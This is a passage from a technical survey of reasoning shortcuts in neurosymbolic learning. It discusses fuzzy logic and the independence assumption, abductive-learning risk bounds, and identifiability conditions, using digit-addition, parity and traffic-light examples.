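The converse fails if the concepts do not determine the label, as in the earlier example of drivers who stop at amber half the time. If the light's colour is the only concept, the identity is the only deterministic map that fits, but a network that assigns amber to red or green with equal probability fits just as well. Neither map in that mixture is optimal alone. For example, a network that always classified amber as red would give "go" zero probability at amber lights, where half the drivers go, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true labels would be infinite.

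Fuzzy logic breaks the first half of the proposition. Logic Tensor Networks compute the truth of "a or b" as a + b − ab by default. Take a mixture with weight λ on "red light only" and 1 − λ on "pedestrian only". The degrees of truth of the two concepts are λ and 1 − λ, so the rule for "stop" scores

λ + (1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ) = 1 − λ + λ².

The score reaches 1 only when λ is 0 or 1. Both maps are optimal, but the mixture is not.

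This failure does not weaken the guarantee, because a method that rejects some mixtures has fewer solutions. A fuzzy logic that accepts too much can weaken it. The Łukasiewicz version of "or" is min(1, a + b). Suppose one network reads two images of zeros and ones, the label is whether at least one of them is a 1, and the data contain only pairs of 0s and pairs of 1s. The only valid deterministic map is the identity. But a network that reads every 0 correctly and gives each image of a 1 a 0.5 probability of being a 1 also gets a perfect score, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

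In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues introduced a condition called *extremality*, which excludes inference layers of this kind so that the guarantee can extend beyond probabilistic logic, including to learned layers. The condition applies to any two concept vectors for which the layer's most likely labels differ. For any blend of the two, the most likely label must have a lower probability than the most likely label for at least one of the original vectors. They prove that, under this condition, a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all.

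The layers score a blend of half "empty road" and half "both" differently. Probabilistic logic gives "stop" a probability of 0.5, and the default fuzzy "or" gives it 0.75. Both are below 1, the value that each vector alone gives its own label. The Łukasiewicz "or" violates the condition because it gives "stop" a score of 1.

### What independent predictions can express

The score 1 − λ + λ² is also a probability. If a network outputs λ for a red light and 1 − λ for a pedestrian, and the two are independent, it is the probability that at least one is present. Logic Tensor Networks keep only one number per concept, so they cannot record that exactly one of two concepts is present when it is unclear which. Most probabilistic systems have the same limitation because they make the *independence assumption*:

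p(c | x) = Π p(cᵢ | x), over every concept i.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, list DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and several others among the systems that make this assumption. The reason is cost. A network for the 21 driving concepts needs 21 probabilities under independence, but a full joint distribution has 2,097,151 free parameters. Independence also speeds up the sum over concept vectors, which is intractable in general.

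Two-bit parity shows how the independence assumption rules out some mixtures of concept maps. Let a and b be the predicted probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, and let the label be 0, meaning that the bits are equal. Under independence, the probability that they differ is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Both terms must be zero for a perfect fit, which leaves only a = b = 0 and a = b = 1. The network can therefore give a probability of 1 to either (0, 0) or (1, 1), but it cannot give each a probability of 0.5. If it sets a = b = 0.5, all four pairs get a probability of 0.25, and the correct label gets only 0.5.

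The car's rule is less restrictive. The probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is now the probability of a red light and b that of a pedestrian, so it equals 1 whenever a = 1 or b = 1. The table lists four joint distributions over these concepts that a network might assign to an image labelled "stop". For each, it gives the probability of "stop" under an independent network with the same marginal probabilities.

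| Belief | a | b | Probability of "stop" | Can an independent network express it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a red light, and perhaps a pedestrian | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| There is a pedestrian, and perhaps a red light | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| There is exactly one of them, equally likely to be either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | no |
| "Red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both" are equally likely | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | no |

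### The shape of the set of solutions

In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues generalised these examples to any rule over yes-or-no concepts. In logic, an *implicant* of a rule is an assignment of values to some of the concepts that guarantees the rule holds whatever values the others take. For "stop", "there is a red light" is an implicant, and so is "there is a pedestrian". They showed that an independent network satisfies a rule with certainty exactly when the values it is certain about form an implicant. This is because the network gives positive probability to every combination of values for the concepts it is undecided about, so the rule is certain to hold only if every combination satisfies it.

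With two concepts, the possible pairs (a, b) form a square. The solutions for "stop" are the two edges where a = 1 or b = 1, which meet at the corner for "both". For two-bit parity, the solutions for each label are two opposite corners. With more concepts, the square becomes a cube or hypercube, and each implicant corresponds to one of its corners, edges or faces. The full set of solutions is the union of the corners, edges and faces for the *prime* implicants, those from which no value can be dropped.

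Two theorems describe this set. It is convex only if there is exactly one prime implicant, in which case the label fixes some concepts and provides no information about the rest. The car's rule has two, and the midpoint between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", (0.5, 0.5), is not a solution. The second theorem uses a graph whose vertices are the concept vectors that satisfy the rule, with an edge between two vectors if some implicant covers both. The solutions are connected exactly when this graph is connected. For "stop", the vector "both" is joined to each of the other two, so the solutions are connected. The graphs for parity and for the sum of two digits have no edges, so the nine digit pairs that add up to 8 are isolated solutions.

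Disconnected solutions matter for training because a network that has started towards the wrong one has to pass through higher loss to leave it. On two-bit parity, any continuous path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through a = 0.5, where the probability of the label is exactly 0.5 whatever the value of b. A network that has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would have to get worse at predicting the labels before it could read the digits correctly.

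These theorems describe the network's output probabilities for one image, so they do not show that gradient descent on the weights of a large network meets the same obstacles. But the set of solutions has a simpler shape without the independence assumption. If a network can output any distribution over concept vectors, its solutions for an image always form a convex set, and the loss is a convex function of the distribution.

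A common objection is that conditioning on a rule can make independent predictions dependent. Suppose the rule is that a traffic light never shows red and green together, and the network gives each colour a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on the rule gives each of the three permitted combinations a probability of one third, which no independent distribution can express. van Krieken and colleagues accept this but argue that training removes the dependence. The unconditioned network satisfies the rule with probability 0.75, so its loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, and training continues to reduce it. At zero loss, the network satisfies the rule with probability 1, so conditioning on the rule changes nothing.

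They illustrated the result with the traffic light example, using no images. The independent model had two parameters and the unrestricted model had four. Gradient descent started both from beliefs that gave the forbidden combination a probability of 0.7. The independent model always ended on one of the two predicted line segments. The unrestricted model ended at many points in the triangle of permitted beliefs, though more often near its corners.

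Adding a term that rewards uncertainty, with a weight of 0.1, brought the unrestricted model close to equal probabilities for the three permitted combinations. The independent model cannot represent that distribution, and it ended at a compromise that gave the forbidden combination a probability of 0.023.

A mixture, which averages several independent distributions, can express more than a single independent distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that two components are enough to connect the solutions, but expressing every permitted belief can take many more. For each label of three-bit parity, the four solutions are isolated points, so a mixture needs four components to express every such belief.

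### Which shortcuts a network can hedge between

If labels cannot distinguish the intended map from a shortcut, a well-calibrated network should be uncertain between them. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) ask when a network that assumes concepts are independent can represent this uncertainty. They assume that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network can compute any function of the input.

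Their main theorem uses confusion sets, which are defined by the maps the network is to mix. If an independent network can give all of these maps positive weight, each confusion set must contain exactly the vectors that satisfy some implicant. As before, this is because the vectors to which an independent network gives positive probability always fix the values of some concepts and take every combination of values for the rest.

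This gives a quick test for yes-or-no concepts, because the number of such vectors is always a power of two. With a joint encoder, the confusion set of each "stop" vector in the car example has three members, so an independent network cannot hedge among all 27 valid maps. A power-of-two size is necessary but not sufficient. For three-bit parity with a separate network for each bit, the confusion set of 000 is {000, 011, 101, 110}, which has four members, but letting two bits vary freely would also produce vectors with odd parity.

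An independent network can still mix two maps if their outputs differ in at most one concept for every covered combination. In the car example, it can mix the intended map with 11 of the 26 shortcuts, such as one that reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever only one of them is present. It cannot mix the intended map with the faulty car's, because their outputs for "pedestrian only" differ in both concepts.

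A second theorem shows that an independent network can express every mixture, with any weights, if and only if each confusion set contains either one vector or two that differ in a single concept. This condition holds for the MNLogic formula over two concepts that is true exactly when c₁ is true. Van Krieken and colleagues consider rules of this kind uninteresting in practice.

A test of the theory used two-bit parity, with images of zeros and ones and a single network that read each image separately. The only shortcut in this task is to swap 0 and 1. All 20 runs learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the shortcut. The networks were highly confident whether or not they read the digits correctly.

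### The argument that independence is not the problem

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) rejects the claim that assuming independent concepts pushes networks towards overconfident solutions. It attributes the overconfidence to the loss in the 2024 paper, which rewards a network when an input satisfies the rule but includes no inputs that violate it. Standard training would also train the network on inputs that violate the rule, such as an image of a traffic light with both lamps on, labelled "violated".

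One test of this used pairs of digit images, where a 1 stands for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off. A separate network classified each image, and the two predictions were independent. When the data included examples with both lamps on, the networks learned to recognise each digit without any digit labels. When the data omitted these examples, the networks predicted "both off" for every input, including inputs with both lamps on.

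The counting formula predicts this result. With separate networks and all four combinations in the data, the intended map is the only valid one. When the data leaves out the combination with both lamps on, eight maps are valid, including one that always outputs "both off". The number of valid maps increased because the data covered fewer combinations, and the independence assumption did not affect it.

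Second, they argue that a network without the independence assumption can also become overconfident. They trained a network that read both images together and output four probabilities, one for each combination of lamps. It gave most of the probability to the same combination for all three kinds of input that satisfied the rule.

They explain this by a theorem of Zombori and colleagues about training in which several outputs are equally acceptable. Let S be the total probability of the acceptable outputs. For a simple model, a gradient step raises the score of an acceptable output with probability p in proportion to

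p × (1/S − 1).

An output that starts at 0.4 therefore gets twice the push of one that starts at 0.2, so any early lead grows. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires call the result "winner-take-all". The push also shrinks to zero as S approaches 1, so training may stop before one output has all the probability. That would explain why the unrestricted model in the 2024 illustration often ended near a corner of the triangle rather than at it.

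The two networks differ in more than independence, however. The independent model had a separate network for each lamp, which leaves one valid map, whereas the other model read both images together, which leaves 27. The second model's poor concepts may therefore come from its joint encoder. Independence alone does not prevent poor concepts. The joint networks that Marconato and colleagues trained on digit addition in 2023 predicted the two digits independently, but most runs still learned a shortcut.

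The third argument is that DeepProbLog is a full programming language, whose rules can produce any dependence between concepts from independent random choices. For two-bit parity, a program could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether the digits are (0, 1) or (1, 0). Marra and colleagues agree that independence restricts particular models, not neuro-symbolic methods in general. They point to systems based on graphical models, in which concepts depend on one another directly. They add that the results on shortcuts remain relevant wherever a model does impose independence.

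### The reply, and two separate claims

van Krieken and colleagues replied in 2025 that the traffic light is the wrong test. If the data include examples with both lamps on, the task has no shortcut for networks that read each lamp separately, so there is nothing to be uncertain about. Two-bit parity does have a shortcut, and in their experiment the data contained both labels. The independent networks still committed to one reading. Negative examples therefore explain the result on the traffic light but do not remove the problem on parity.

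They accept that a program with extra random choices can represent any distribution, but adding those choices changes the program. Most benchmarks supply fixed rules and a fixed set of concepts, and researchers usually train networks with independent predictions on these benchmarks without modifying them.

The dispute partly conflates two claims. The first, that assuming independence creates shortcuts, is false for deterministic maps. Even under independence, a network can express any deterministic map by setting each concept's probability to 0 or 1, so the assumption doesn't change the number of valid maps. By Proposition 3, no mixture is optimal when the intended map is the only valid one, so in that case the assumption excludes no solution.

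The other claim is that, when several maps are valid, assuming independence restricts a network that fits the labels to one of them or to a narrow set of mixtures. The theorems support this, but they do not show that a network without the assumption will spread probability across the valid maps. The winner-take-all result suggests that ordinary training may make that network settle on one map as well.

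Assuming independence is also a limitation when the image does not determine the concepts, even without shortcuts. Suppose glare makes it impossible to see which lamp of a traffic light is on, though exactly one must be. The correct probabilities are 0.5 for "red only" and 0.5 for "green only". A network that treats the lamps as independent and gives each a 0.5 probability of being on would also give "both on" a probability of 0.25.

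### Experiments with models that allow dependence

The 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues compares three models on the traffic light and on two-bit parity. The first predicts the two concepts independently. The second, a joint model, takes both images as a single input and outputs a probability for each of the four pairs. The third, an autoregressive model, predicts the first concept and then the second given the first.

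Each model was trained with two losses. The ordinary loss trains the network to increase the total probability of the correct label class. The uniform loss trains it to spread its probability evenly over all concept vectors in that class. The table gives concept accuracy and calibration error, both in percent.

| Model and loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error | Parity: concept accuracy | Parity: calibration error |
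|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent, uniform | 46.3 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Joint, ordinary | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

Label accuracy was above 99% in every case except the independent model with the uniform loss, which reached 70.6% on the traffic light and 51.5% on parity. That model could spread its probability only by losing label accuracy. On parity, the independent distribution that best matches an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives each digit a probability of 0.5, which predicts the label no better than guessing.

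On parity, no model can do much better than 50% on average without concept labels, because the parity labels fit both readings equally well. Calibration is therefore the useful comparison. The joint and autoregressive models were much better calibrated with the uniform loss than the independent model was with either loss. When the two digits differed, the joint model gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of about 0.5 each.

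With the ordinary loss, the autoregressive model behaved like the independent one. Its average concept accuracy on parity was 45.0% with a standard deviation of 51 points, as one would expect if nearly every run read the digits either correctly or the wrong way round. The model could have expressed the even split but did not learn it. For this loss, the comparison does not support van Krieken and colleagues' 2024 conjecture that independent models are more likely than expressive ones to settle on a single shortcut. Dropping independence helped only when combined with a loss that encouraged uncertainty.

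On the traffic light, which has no shortcuts, that loss lowered the autoregressive model's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%. The joint model reached 75.7%, about the score of a network that reports both lamps as off unless both are on. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can solve the traffic light and remain uncertain on parity. But in their results, the best loss for one task was not the best for the other, so someone would need to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing a loss. A solver can determine this when the covered concept combinations are known.

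Other methods combine models that each assume concepts are independent. BEARS, a 2024 method, trains an ensemble of such networks and averages their predictions. If the members learn different valid maps, the average is a mixture that no single member could represent. Repeating the same training several times would not guarantee different maps. On two-bit parity, if each run is equally likely to learn either valid map, five runs all learn the same one with probability 1/16. BEARS therefore encourages its members to differ.

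*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper by the same group as the two papers on independence, describes models that fill in the concepts over several steps. Each step treats the concepts it predicts as independent, so the usual fast calculations still apply, but later steps depend on values chosen earlier. On parity, such a model can choose the first bit at random and then set the second to match the label. Van Krieken and colleagues report that, on the benchmark suite rsbench, diffusion models did significantly better than models that assume independence.

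Averaging a trained network's output over the symmetries of the rules, as described earlier, also produces predictions in which the concepts are dependent. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that this averaging gave better-calibrated predictions on their digit tasks than an ensemble trained for diversity, and it needs only one network. They also point out that the uncertainty is lost if a system keeps only the probability of its most probable concept vector, because an even split and a confident choice then look the same.

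## Guarantees for abductive learning and for learning from finite data

A count of valid maps applies to a network that fits the label distribution perfectly. But real training sets are finite, and abductive learning also trains on one guessed concept vector per example while the network is still inaccurate. Several groups have worked out when such training recovers the intended concepts.

### One round of abductive learning

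For each training example, a reasoning program finds the concept vectors that give the observed label under K. Abductive learning uses a distance or a score to select one of these vectors, then trains the extractor as if that vector were the true one.

Suppose one network reads each digit separately, and an example shows a 3 and a 5 with the label 8. For the first image, the network gives probability 0.5 to 3 and 0.4 to 2. For the second, it gives 0.6 to 6 and 0.3 to 5. It predicts (3, 6), which adds to 9, so the reasoning program looks for pairs that add to 8.

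| Candidate | Digits that differ from (3, 6) | Probability under the network |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| (2, 6) | 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| The other seven pairs | 2 | at most 0.01 each |

The Hamming distance, which counts the digits that differ, gives a tie between (3, 5) and (2, 6). The network's probabilities favour (2, 6), and training on that pair pushes it towards reading the 3 as 2 and the 5 as 6. Suppose the probabilities for images of a 3 become 0.6 for 2 and 0.3 for 3. The next time this example comes up, the network predicts (2, 6), which has the correct sum. The search returns that prediction unchanged, and training reinforces the mistake.

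Other examples can break the cycle. Given two 3s with the label 6, the network now predicts (2, 2). The most probable pair with the correct sum is (3, 3), so this example pushes the network towards the right reading. Choosing the pair closest in Hamming distance would not have helped, because it would select (2, 4) or (4, 2), which change one digit, over (3, 3), which changes two. If 3s and 5s occur only beside each other, no example contradicts the wrong reading.

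The order of the examples may also matter. A pair with the label 0 has only one candidate, so the network's mistakes cannot affect the selection. *Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025) reports much better concepts on difficult tasks when training on simple samples before complex ones.

### Shortcut risk and the complexity of the knowledge

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, measure how far training on labels falls short of training on concepts. Their *shortcut risk* is

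R = L − L̂.

L is the expected cross-entropy loss on the true concepts, which are unavailable during training. L̂ is the average label loss on the training set. A network with a low label loss and a high concept loss has a high shortcut risk.

They also define the *complexity* D of the knowledge as the average number of concept vectors that contradict the label of a training example. If |C| is the number of concept vectors, then |C| − D is the average number of candidates per example. For digit addition with all 100 pairs equally frequent, D is 93.3, which leaves 6.7 candidates on average. D depends on the data as well as the rule. If every example is a pair of 0s, one candidate remains, and if every example is a 0 beside a 1, two remain.

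The largest possible value of D is |C| − 1, reached when every label has a single candidate. Yang and colleagues prove that if D is below this maximum and the extractor can be any function, some extractor has zero label loss and infinite concept loss. Whenever a label has more than one candidate, this extractor assigns probability 1 to a wrong one, so the correct candidate gets probability 0 and its loss, −ln 0, is infinite. An infinite concept loss does not mean that most concepts are wrong, because assigning probability 0 to the correct candidate in one rare situation is enough to produce it.

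A finite bound therefore requires some restriction on the extractor. Yang and colleagues give bounds for two restrictions:

- If the largest probability that the network gives to any concept vector is at most η times the smallest, the expected risk is at most ½ ln(|C| − D) + ½ ln|C| + ln η. This restriction is meant to represent label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.
- If the network never gives a wrong concept vector a probability above ε, the expected risk is at most ½ ln(|C| − D) plus a term that vanishes as ε goes to zero. This restriction is meant to represent pre-training on annotated data.

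For a finite training set of N examples, the bounds gain terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√N and a term for the flexibility of the network. The rest of each bound remains no matter how large N is.

Both bounds fall as the knowledge becomes more complex, but they are loose. On digit addition, a network that reads every pair correctly with probability 0.99 has a risk of at most 0.01. It can satisfy the first restriction only if η is at least 9,801, which makes the bound about 12.4. With ε = 0.001, the second restriction requires the correct pair to have a probability of at least 0.901. That requirement alone limits the concept loss to 0.10, whereas the theorem's bound is at least 0.95.

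### How the choice of candidate changes the risk

For abductive learning, Yang and colleagues replace L̂ with the loss on the selected candidates. They prove that if the method picks candidates at random, the shortcut risk is lower than with the ordinary label loss by at least

(ln|C| / (|C| − 1)) × (|C| − D̂ − 1),

where D̂ is the complexity measured on the training set. On digit addition this is about 0.27. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* credits them with a proof that abductive learning reduces shortcut risk when the distance function is appropriate.

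For random selection, however, the comparison holds the network fixed, so the concept loss L is the same for both methods, and the risk is lower only because the loss on random candidates is higher. A network that reads every digit perfectly has a concept loss of zero and an infinite loss on random candidates, so its shortcut risk is minus infinity. The theorem therefore does not show that random selection leads to better concepts.

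A further theorem says more about learning. Suppose that the selection picks each wrong candidate with a probability of at most κ. Under the first restriction, the expected risk is then at most

η² × (|C| − D − 1) × κ,

and a similar bound holds under the second. As κ approaches zero, the selected candidates become the true concepts and training becomes ordinary supervised learning. The difficulty moves to finding a distance function that is usually right before the network has learned anything.

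Yang and colleagues tested several selection rules on digit addition. They built six datasets of 30,000 examples each, with dataset averages of 7.40 to 8.80 candidates per example, and repeated each experiment five times. One rule used the network's own current confidence, as in the worked example. Another used the confidence of a separate pre-trained network that stayed fixed and classified only 38% of test digits correctly. The table gives concept accuracy in percent for three of the six datasets.

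| Method | 7.40 candidates | 7.96 candidates | 8.80 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 | 53.2 | 2.8 |
| Semantic Loss | 33.8 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 39.1 | 19.0 | 7.2 |
| Abductive, random candidate | 82.2 | 62.8 | 31.6 |
| Abductive, Hamming distance | 80.6 | 62.8 | 19.5 |
| Abductive, own confidence | 89.6 | 82.1 | 4.0 |
| Abductive, fixed pre-trained network | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

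Accuracy mostly falls as the number of candidates rises, as the theory predicts, but many of the averages are unstable. At 7.40 candidates, random selection had a standard deviation of 32 points, and DeepProbLog did worse than it did at 7.96. When the network's own confidence guided selection, it did well on the easier datasets but fell to 4.0% on the hardest. Guessing would give about 10%, so these networks had learned consistent misreadings, as one would expect if early mistakes reinforced themselves.

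The fixed network produced accurate concepts at every level despite its own weak accuracy. Training never updates it, so its mistakes cannot grow. But it contributes information that labels and rules do not supply, so this result does not show that abduction alone can resolve the ambiguity.

On the driving task, the same method raised concept accuracy from 57.7% for DeepProbLog to 85.1%, and label accuracy from 69.0% to 74.0%. The concept accuracy is hard to interpret because most of the 21 concepts are absent from most frames. Based on the paper's annotation counts, a network that always predicted that every concept was absent would score between 83% and 88%.

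### A rank condition on the knowledge

Tao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, derive a test of the knowledge that can be run before training. The test assumes that one network classifies every image in an example. It uses the statistical information that an image's position and the example's label carry about what the image shows.

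Take handwritten equations of the form "a and b = c", where each symbol is 0 or 1 and every equation is correct. There are four correct equations: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If they are equally frequent, the 0s and 1s occur in the three positions with these probabilities:

| Image shows | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
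| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

The two rows differ, so images of a 0 and images of a 1 have different position statistics. A model that learned to predict position from an image could use the table to infer the digit.

With several labels, each column of the matrix stands for a combination of position and label. Tao and colleagues prove that if the matrix has *full row rank*, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, a network that minimises the loss for predicting these combinations recovers the true concepts. Computing this loss requires the frequencies of the concepts, because the network's concept probabilities are passed through the matrix.

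The link to abductive learning is weaker. They prove that this loss is at most the abductive loss with random candidates plus a constant, so reducing the abductive loss lowers an upper bound on this loss. For M images per example and a rarest label with probability b, the constant is ln M − ln b. On digit addition it is ln 2 + ln 100, or about 5.3. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability for every image has a loss of at most 3.7, so the bound is uninformative here.

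Two-bit parity shows that the gap can matter. If 30% of the images are 1s, an image of a 0 has the label "different" 30% of the time, and an image of a 1 has it 70% of the time. The rows differ, so the condition holds, and someone who knew the frequencies could identify the digits. But random selection proposes 0 and 1 equally often for every image, so the network learns nothing. Swapping 0 and 1 also fits every label. If the two digits are equally frequent, the rows are identical and the condition fails.

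Random selection does work on digit addition, because it proposes the correct value most often. For an image of a 3, the value 3 is possible whatever the sum, while 2 is impossible when the sum is 12 and 4 is impossible when the sum is 3. If all pairs of digits are equally frequent, the method proposes 3 in 14.7% of cases, narrowly ahead of 2 at 13.3% and 4 at 12.2%.

Tao and colleagues compared four selection rules on addition, using MNIST digits and Kuzushiji, a dataset of cursive Japanese characters with ten classes. They also trained a network directly on the position-and-label loss. The table gives mean accuracy on individual images, in percent, over six runs.

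| Method | MNIST | Kuzushiji |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 92.0 | 73.2 |
| Average of the losses on all candidates | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Most probable candidate | 96.4 | 90.0 |
| Nearest candidate (Hamming distance) | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Position-and-label loss | 98.0 | 90.0 |

Selection that depends on the network's predictions helped here because the predictions improved during training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of selection gave the worst abductive result on the hardest dataset.

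The condition also predicted failures. For correct additions written in binary, the matrix has rank 4, equal to the number of symbols (0, 1, + and =). For decimal additions, it has rank 7 but there are 12 symbols, and training with the position-and-label loss gave an accuracy below 50%. Performance dropped once the number base exceeded 5. Tao and colleagues also tested randomly generated logical rules, and networks mostly reached high accuracy when the matrix had full rank and stayed close to guessing when it did not.

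Concepts can be identifiable even when the rank condition fails. Suppose the label indicates whether the first of two digits is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. If all pairs are equally frequent, the statistics for a 4 are halfway between those for a 3 and those for a 5, and the matrix has rank 2 instead of 10. Yet with a shared encoder and complete data, the identity is the only valid map. The condition can fail here because the matrix summarises each image separately and discards which images occurred together. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work that learned decimal equations by also assuming that similar images have similar labels.

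### Learnability as a unique solution

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, keep the joint information but assume more about the network. They assume that it gives two images the same output if and only if the images show the same concept value. The images are then already grouped by digit, and training only has to determine which digit each group represents. They suggest that pre-training on unlabelled images can bring a network close to this state.

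Assigning a concept value to each group is a constraint satisfaction problem, which He and Li call the *derived* problem of the task. Each group is a variable whose possible values are the concept values, and each training example adds a constraint. Under their assumption, the solutions are one-to-one mappings, and a solver can list them before training.

Their main theorem has two further assumptions: the number of possible concept vectors, |B|, is finite, and each occurs with a probability of at least κ. The task is then learnable if and only if the derived problem has one solution. If there are two, both fit any amount of data equally well. If there is one, the concept error is at most ε once the number of examples N satisfies

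N > (1/κ) × ln(|B| / ε).

The proof bounds the probability that some concept vector is missing from the training set. Each one is missing with probability at most (1 − κ)^N, so the probability that any is missing is at most |B| × e^(−κN). If none is missing, only the correct mapping fits the data and the error is zero. The result is therefore best read as a bound on the expected error, or on the probability of any error.

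For digit addition with 100 equally frequent pairs and ε = 0.01, 922 examples are enough. The bound is cautious because it requires every pair to occur, although nine well-chosen pairs determine all the digits for a shared encoder. If one pair has a frequency of only 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to about 92,000, even if that pair adds no information. For the driving task, the bound exceeds 4 million examples even if the task permits only the 262,144 concept vectors that fit the rules as Yang and colleagues list them. The bound also excludes the images needed to first sort the digits into groups.

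When there are several solutions, He and Li count the concept values on which the solutions disagree, d, out of L values in total. As the amount of data grows, the average concept error of the networks that fit the data is at most d/L. This bound assumes that all values are equally frequent, since otherwise a few values on which the solutions disagree could account for most of the images.

The number of solutions is a poor guide to the error, as addition with remainders shows. If the label is the remainder of the sum after division by 9, there are two one-to-one solutions, because the network can exchange 0 and 9, and d/L = 0.2. Division by 10 also gives two, but the second shifts every digit by 5, so that 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. The two solutions then disagree on all ten digits, and d/L = 1.

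Training on several such tasks can remove the ambiguity. The remainder after division by 2, 3 or 4 leaves all ten digits ambiguous on its own, but combining 3 and 4 leaves a single solution. Combining 2 and 3 still leaves eight digits ambiguous, because 0 can be swapped with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8, and 3 with 9.

The count of eight disputed digits assumes that the network never reads two different digits as the same one. Without this assumption, a network could read the digits 0 to 9 as 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every reading is wrong by 3, so every sum is wrong by 0 or 6, which changes neither remainder. All ten digits would then be in dispute.

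He and Li tested the theory with pre-trained networks on four image datasets, with five runs each. Their loss adds up the probabilities of at most 16 candidates, and for sums of two digits it is the same as DeepProbLog's. On addition and multiplication of numbers with one to four digits, networks that fitted the labels also learned accurate concepts. On remainder tasks with a high d, concept accuracy stayed low as the training set grew. Combining division by 3 with division by 4 made the concepts learnable, but combining division by 2 with division by 3 did not, as the theory predicts. Because they pre-trained every network, the experiments do not test what happens when the assumption about separate groups fails.

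### A condition that holds for every data distribution

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, asked which rules allow learning for every data distribution when one network reads all M inputs of an example and those inputs are independent draws. Their condition, *M-unambiguity*, requires that M copies of one concept value never give the same label as M copies of another. It is necessary because the data might consist of a single image, so that every example is M copies of it, and it is also sufficient. Sums and products meet the condition, but two-bit parity does not, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a label. For two inputs, the number of examples needed for a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², or as 1/ε if changing one particular input always changes the label, as in a sum. Unlike M-unambiguity, having a unique valid map depends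 on the dataset as well as the rule. Comparing two digits leaves only the identity if the data are complete, but it violates M-unambiguity because every pair of equal digits has the label "equal". Addition satisfies M-unambiguity, yet 36 maps fit MNIST-EvenOdd. The pairs in that dataset are not independent draws, since independent draws that can produce a 4 beside a 6 would also produce a 4 beside a 4. He and Li object that many rules do not accept M copies of the same value.

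### How these results relate to the count

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues present the counting and statistical approaches as two formalisations built on the same data process. Counting determines which maps remain when data are unlimited, while the statistical results describe what follows from minimising the loss on a finite sample.

The approaches also differ in the extractors they allow. The counting formula works with any set of maps. The impossibility result by Yang and colleagues allows every function of the input, which corresponds to a joint encoder, while the other three approaches assume one network for all the objects. He and Li's criterion is the counting formula restricted to one-to-one maps of a shared encoder. The table applies each criterion to four tasks. The first three have complete data and equally frequent concept values, and the fourth uses its 16 training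 pairs.

| Task | Average number of candidates (Yang and colleagues) | Rank of the matrix (Tao and colleagues) | One-to-one maps that fit (He and Li) | M-unambiguous rule (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 6.7 | 10 of 10 | 1 | yes |
| Comparison of two digits | 41.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 | no |
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 | no |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 8 | 3 of 10 | 2 | yes, but the pairs are not independent draws |

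Ranking tasks by their average number of candidates makes parity the least ambiguous, although a shared encoder can learn the wrong bits on parity and cannot do so on a sum. The average ignores the constraints that images place on one another through the shared network. In the comparison task, only the intended map fits the data, but a method that selects candidates at random would still fail, because it proposes each digit with the same frequency for a 4 as for a mixture of 3s and 5s.

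Uniqueness among one-to-one maps is a weaker guarantee than uniqueness among all maps. MNIST-Half meets He and Li's criterion, but a network that maps different digits to the same concept can still learn a shortcut on it.

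## When a wrong concept map does no harm

The guarantees so far require a single concept map to fit the data, and many tasks do not meet that requirement. The data may still narrow the valid maps to several that differ only by relabellings known in advance, such as exchanging the left and right digits of a sum. The concepts are then *identifiable up to symmetry*. Whether this is enough depends on how the concepts are used. Marconato and colleagues argue in their 2026 overview that shortcuts are not a problem if the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rules. They become a problem when someone reuses the concepts with other rules or reads them as an explanation.

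### A test for a new task

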